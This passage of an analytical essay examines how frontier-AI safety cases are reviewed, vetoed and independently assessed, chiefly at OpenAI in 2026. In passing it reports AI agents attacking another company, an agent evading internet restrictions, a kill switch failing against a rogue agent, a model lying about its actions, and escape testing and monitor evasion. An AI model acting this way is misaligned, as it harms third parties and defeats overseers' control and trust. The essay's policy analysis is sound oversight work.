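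In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models write 960 reviews of four assurance cases. The models gave useful comments when the prompt led them through the review step by step. DeepSeek-R1, for example, noticed that nothing supported the claim that an infusion pump was protected against overdose. But all four sometimes invented things, such as parts of the argument that did not exist, and their scores for the same case agreed about as often as they would by chance. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones probably invent less.

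Models could also search every safety case for defeaters. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, studied 171 defeaters that a model had written about a car's cruise control and the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider. Two safety experts had scored how well each defeater identified the flaw, its location and why it mattered. Each expert gave between 67% and 73% of the defeaters the top score for identifying why the flaw mattered, which is encouraging.

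But the experts often scored the same defeater differently. For the cruise control, they gave the reason the same score for 42 of 75 defeaters, about what chance would produce. Their agreement on the other parts ranged from slight to moderate. Chance agreement is high when most scores are good, so these figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Still, a company that received 100 machine-written defeaters could dismiss many of them and find an expert to support each dismissal.

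Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to grade the defeaters automatically, and it scored 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It learned from defeaters the experts had agreed on, so it can grade disputed ones consistently but wrongly. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls language-model tools for finding defeaters promising, but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgement.

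On balance, these studies weaken the case for requiring a written safety case and strengthen the case for requiring that someone challenge its argument. A model can already produce a well-formed argument with references, so a tidy safety case is no longer much evidence that anyone thought hard about the system. The independent adviser on the Nimrod signed off without reading the reports, and a steady supply of neat machine-written ones would make doing so more tempting. Machine-written doubts are more useful because an engineer can investigate them, and a false alarm takes some time to check but doesn't make an unsafe system look safe. They would mislead readers mainly if a developer published only the doubts it could easily answer. *Defeater Cards* warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and its rule that writers should justify each dismissal is a sensible protection.

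### A place where templates could be fixed

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could make one company's outline the standard for everyone. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on the body with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is modelled on FINRA, through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself.

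According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies first wanted federal oversight. People familiar with the plan told The Information, in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, that by late September the companies were going ahead without it and hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The lack of federal oversight is an important difference from FINRA, which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

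The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would mainly set practical benchmarks for the safety commitments that the three companies have already made in public. It would also help developers test models before release (*ETV Bharat's Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it, and had not decided whether it would assess models itself. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, so a shared template might not cover one of the largest developers.

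Templates for safety cases would be a natural next step from benchmarks. OpenAI's September list of controls could become the outline for every training run. The three companies know more about their models than any regulator does, and they could update a shared argument as soon as an incident at one of them exposed a flaw in it. But they would also be writing the form they have to fill in. They might leave out a claim that all three find hard to support, such as one about sandbagging, and a reviewer working from the outline would see no blank field to alert them to the omission.

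A body of this kind could limit the damage by standardising the questions and leaving the answers to each developer. It could specify what a safety case has to define, such as the attacker, the harm and the setting, and publish the conditions under which each reusable argument holds. Each developer would then have to show, with evidence from its current model, that those conditions are met. The body would also need a way to withdraw an argument for all its users at once, since a mistake in a shared step affects all of them.

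## Who can reject a safety case, and whether a rejection stops anything

Withdrawing a faulty template would not stop the training runs that relied on it unless someone also had the power to stop them. For now, most of the people with that power work for the developers. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines describe how its staff would use that power, and outsiders can compare them with what the company has done since.

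### Three vetoes and a dissent

Before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues, the team responsible writes a safety case. A colleague who was not involved in making the argument then writes a dissent. According to 卜, this person looks for flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to a group of senior leaders that includes the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.

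The dissenter's separate estimate is useful. If the training team puts the chance of a serious escape at 1 in 1,000 and the dissenter puts it at 1 in 50, the leaders have to find out why the estimates differ by a factor of twenty. If the dissenter had only listed objections, the team could have replied to each one without changing its own estimate.

Giving each leader a veto also makes a flawed safety case more likely to be stopped. If each of the three would notice a fatal flaw half the time, independently of the others, at least one would notice it seven times out of eight, but a majority would notice it only half the time. The advantage shrinks if the three tend to miss the same things, which is likely when they read the same documents and work to the same deadlines.

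A reorganisation at OpenAI in July may have made the vetoes less independent. The safety teams and Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems, now report to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). If Glaese and Jain both hold vetoes, one veto holder reports to the other. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, which the York engineers also want. A head of safety who helps shape a run from the start will understand it better but may find it harder to stop.

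Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* proposes giving vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff as well, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. Neither he nor 卜 lists anyone from security among the veto holders, although the safety case has to show that the model can't escape its sandbox.

People outside the company who would suffer the damage have no say either. Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, takes OpenAI's position to be that the training must happen and the company will try to minimize incidents. He thinks a company should first guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems, and that any difficulty in combining this with good training is the company's problem. This would put the burden of proof on the company, as a safety case does.

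The duty to respond to a dissent is also weaker than a duty to resolve it. DeepMind's researchers listed ten doubts about their own argument and said the argument would still hold in the near future. A training team could reply to a dissent the same way, and the veto holders would have to decide whether the reply was good enough.

### How outsiders could tell that the procedure is in use

OpenAI was still introducing the procedure internally when it published the guidelines, and it does not appear to have released a dissent, a reply or a record of a veto since. Outsiders would not learn much from a count of vetoes, because a team that expects a refusal will probably fix its safety case or drop the run before anyone votes. They would learn more from what teams changed after reading a dissent, and from when the dissent arrived. If it arrived after the company had reserved the computing power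 and announced a release, the leaders were probably under pressure to approve.

OpenAI could also test its reviewers by giving them safety cases that contain deliberate mistakes. Ten such trials would reveal poor reviewers but could not prove that reviewers were good. Even if the reviewers caught all ten mistakes, their miss rate could still be as high as about 26%, by the same calculation used for the thousand failed attacks.

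### Stopping a run that has already started

The guidelines give auditors and internal overseers, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, access to each safety case, and call for a pause if a new finding could invalidate the case. But someone must first decide that the finding is serious enough, and the people best placed to notice it are often on the team whose run would be paused.

OpenAI's monitoring rules handle this better for urgent alerts. When a monitor flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, as Help Net Security reported in August. Uncertainty is therefore enough to stop the activity. A similar rule for safety cases might give a team two days to show that its argument still holds after a new finding,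 and require the team to pause the run if it can't.

The pause also has to work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency before he resigned, cites an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. His broader complaint is that OpenAI waits for problems to emerge and then fixes them. A safety case is meant to prevent that, but the company can't act on it if the controls fail. The safety case should therefore include the claim that staff can stop the run, along with results from testing whether they can.

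### What happened to earlier warnings

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that, months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The reporters saw the messages. The employees said that no additional security followed.

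Under the September procedure, a warning like this could go into a dissent, and the training team would have to answer it in a form auditors could read. A reply that only mentioned the release date would look bad. This is an improvement, but the procedure may be too narrow. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a dissent would have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack only if OpenAI counted them as part of a training run.

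Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, they said in an open letter that they believed they were fired for safety advocacy and that OpenAI's stated reason, mishandling sensitive information, was a pretext. OpenAI replied that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns (full statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). Neither side has published enough for outsiders to judge who is right.

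The dismissals matter more for outside review than for internal dissent. Somebody who writes a dissent under the procedure gives it to colleagues, as the company asked, but the three researchers lost their jobs in a dispute that included sharing information with an outside safety organisation. Whether or not OpenAI was justified, employees now have reason to be more careful about talking to external assessors.

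### What the November agreements allow

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying its November agreements with the four outside assessors support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. Altman's September pledge of "employee-like access" was more ambitious.

| Assessor | What it examines | Time and access | Main limits |
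|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI approves which staff it can interview and may ask for redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One run only; a wider assessment of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
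| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with selected models, test results and safety case documentation | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Researchers who work inside OpenAI | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

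Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. These terms are better than the ones METR accepted in June, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post (METR, 2026).

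Statements from employees are harder to publish. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to thezvi. Readers would not learn what the engineer said.

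Apollo also can't receive such a warning in confidence from an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. If one contacts the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The rule makes sense as protection for trade secrets, but it gives an employee worried about how managers would react little reason to approach Apollo.

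Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews are important because employees can tell reviewers what the reviewers have missed. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people outside the approved list.

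Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and gives each assessor different terms. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but the published terms support much of the criticism. Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, says he saw external auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at the company, although Altman had already promised far more.

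Short, narrow engagements can still produce good evidence. METR can choose its own priorities within the run it examines, and a single well-studied run could show that OpenAI's monitors miss a common kind of misbehaviour. A narrow scope is a greater problem when the fault lies in something OpenAI left out. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which Mowshowitz considers the main job of an outside evaluator. Outsiders would therefore not learn from them whether a dissent changed a decision or whether a leader withdrew a veto under pressure.

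### Do the assessors judge the safety cases?

The assessors mostly don't evaluate the safety cases themselves. Only Transluce's list of materials mentions safety case documentation, and Transluce's task is to examine the alignment tests. It might conclude that the tests are poor, which would weaken any argument that relies on them, but OpenAI hasn't asked it to judge whether the argument as a whole succeeds.

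Apollo's four claims about subversion look like steps in a safety case. A safety case for a training run would need some of them, along with claims about containment, misuse, and how much risk is acceptable. Even if Apollo confirmed all four claims, the run could still be too dangerous to continue, for instance because the sandbox was weak.

An assessor's finding could still stop a run under OpenAI's own rules. If a safety case relied on monitors to detect a certain kind of reasoning, and Apollo showed that they couldn't, the September guidelines would call for OpenAI to start its pause plan. OpenAI would decide whether the finding was serious enough. Apollo could object publicly in its report, but the two reports may come months after the decision.

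### Review time and release dates

Mowshowitz complained in late September that OpenAI was already preparing a successor to GPT-6 Astra less than a month after its release. Chen wrote in a July memo to staff, reported by PYMNTS, that release cycles "have come down greatly". If OpenAI released a model every month, four would come out while Apollo did its work.

The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took three months, but its six part-time reviewers spent only about 78 working days on it in total. Working full-time, they could have finished in about 13 working days, or under three weeks. A developer that finished its safety case a month before release could wait for a full-time review like that.

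The total amount of work looks manageable too. If five developers each released six models a year, and each model needed one safety case that took 78 days to review, the reviews would take 2,340 days, or about 11 full-time reviewers working 220 days a year. Safety cases for four dangers per model would require about 43 reviewers, and reviewing all of these before training, before internal use and before release would require about 128. This is a small workforce by the industry's standards, although few people have the skills to do the reviews.

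These figures probably understate the effort, because the DeepMind reviewers read only published documents, and reviewers inside a company have far more to read. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Their time on site was extended from two days to six, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones. Greenblatt said the agents' output often left out key details or was wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

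Experts' first judgements can also be wrong. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security holes in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that it at first thought no attacker could exploit. After further analysis, its testers combined the holes with a technique for hijacking AI agents and took over a session about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). If they had stopped at their first judgement, they might have supported a claim that the product was safe.

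Late changes can also prevent outside reviewers from verifying a model's safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem in GPT-5.5 before launch, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked every verified serious cyber jailbreak. AISI, however, could not run the tests needed to verify the final configuration. For an outside review to count, a company would have to stop changing the model and its safeguards before the review ends, or let the reviewers check each change.

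Assessors who stay inside a company would save time on later models, because they could review what had changed since the last safety case instead of starting again. OpenAI and Transluce plan to take a step in this direction in early 2027, with a second assessment of about eight weeks and wider access. But the longer assessors stay, the more their work depends on an invitation the company can withdraw.

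### Which public bodies could say no

Britain's offshore regulator challenges each operator's safety case, but frontier AI has no equivalent in the United States. CAISI and AISI test models under voluntary agreements. The Trump administration's process for reviewing powerful models before release is also voluntary, according to RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026). If CAISI or AISI found a safety case inadequate, it could tell the company and perhaps the public, but the company could still release the model.

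The European AI Office can't delay a release by rejecting a developer's justification, but after release the AI Act lets the European Commission request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That power is hard to use against internal training, because no one outside the company can buy or download the model.

American states have tried to use the courts. In September, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order halting the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved OpenAI's guardrails. If a judge granted the order, that third party would gain something like the power to refuse a safety case. Mowshowitz, who reported the motion, was unsure that the lawsuit had merit. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

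California and Delaware also have some power over OpenAI's board, because they obtained 20 concessions when they allowed the company to restructure. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), requires directors to consider only the company's mission when deciding on safety and security. If directors approved a dangerous run for commercial reasons, a state could argue that they had broken this promise. The safety case and the dissent would then be important evidence, so directors have a reason to read both.

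Legislators who wanted safety cases to be rejected before harm occurs would have to choose who makes that decision. One developer has proposed private assessors, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that somebody would have to build this industry from scratch. The institute thinks that, with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. The arithmetic above supports the claim about speed, since a few dozen experts could work in one office.

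The institute also thinks that liability for severe harm would give the developer's other obligations consequences, and that the proposal leaves this liability mostly undefined. Liability would matter especially for safety cases, because a company that had to pay for a disaster would want to find out whether its argument was sound, not just to get it approved.

### Decisions that might have turned on a safety case

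OpenAI has paused or cancelled several pieces of work since the summer, and some public decisions come close to a test of whether safety cases matter:

| Decision | What prompted it | Role of a safety case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses internal access to a long-running model (announced July 2026) | Failures during use that its tests had missed | None known |
| OpenAI pauses training for two weeks and holds back its largest run (August 2026) | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might reach the Critical cyber level | None known; OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment |
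| OpenAI pauses training on its most capable models (September 2026) | An agent got round internet restrictions | None known |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Poor results on alignment tests | None known |
| OpenAI resumes frontier training (October 2026) | Stronger containment | Unclear |
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | A planned release | The model card cites DeepMind's safety case, but its reviewers couldn't establish whether it influenced the decision |

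In the July case, OpenAI gave some employees access to a model that could work on a task for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved its monitoring, and then restored limited access. The response was sensible, but it came after the model had misbehaved. A safety case written before the internal release would have had to explain why tests on shorter tasks were good evidence about longer ones, and a reviewer might have rejected it on that point.

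The August hold comes closest to the reasoning of a safety case. OpenAI held back the large run and first ran smaller training runs and tests to validate its safeguards and gather evidence. It treated missing evidence as a reason not to proceed, which is the burden of proof that Buhl and colleagues want. But it did so only after its agents had attacked another company, so the episode doesn't show that OpenAI would apply the same burden without such an attack.

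The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a weaker example than it first appears. The decision concerned shipping the model to users, for which Jain said OpenAI has "an extremely high bar". OpenAI hopes to use the same underlying model for further reinforcement learning, so the work continues. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. An assistant that lies about what it has done is a bad product as well as a safety problem, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to shelve it.

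OpenAI's October resumption of frontier training is the best available test because it came after the company published the guidelines on 28 September. By 23 October, OpenAI was describing how it was resuming training. *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains the change mainly through better containment, which the company tested by having its strongest models look for ways out.

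This is strong evidence for one branch of a safety case. A reviewer would also want to know how likely the models were to try to escape, how often monitors would notice an attempt, and who judged the remaining risk acceptable. If OpenAI's leaders saw a full safety case with a dissent before they allowed training to resume, publishing even a redacted version would show that the procedure works. In November, OpenAI said its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases", but it named no run or release that a safety case had delayed.

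Greenblatt expects companies to go ahead even when they can't make a convincing safety argument. The pauses show that a company will sometimes give up time and money for safety, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of his view. But every pause in the table followed an incident or a bad test result, and he never claimed that companies would ignore those. His forecast is about a company that has had no recent disaster and whose tests look fine, but whose staff still can't explain why the next model is safe.

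OpenAI's own statements support Greenblatt on that question. In September it still regarded safety cases as an aspiration, yet it was resuming training less than four weeks later. It may have had good reasons, since a partial safety case is better than none and offline training is safer than what came before. Buhl and colleagues would still have wanted an adequate safety argument before training resumed.

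The first outside evidence may come from Transluce, whose planned assessment in early 2027 would include information on how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions. If it shows that OpenAI delayed a model because a dissenter's objection went unanswered, rather than because of an incident or failed test, that would be the first known decision of the kind that supporters of safety cases predict.
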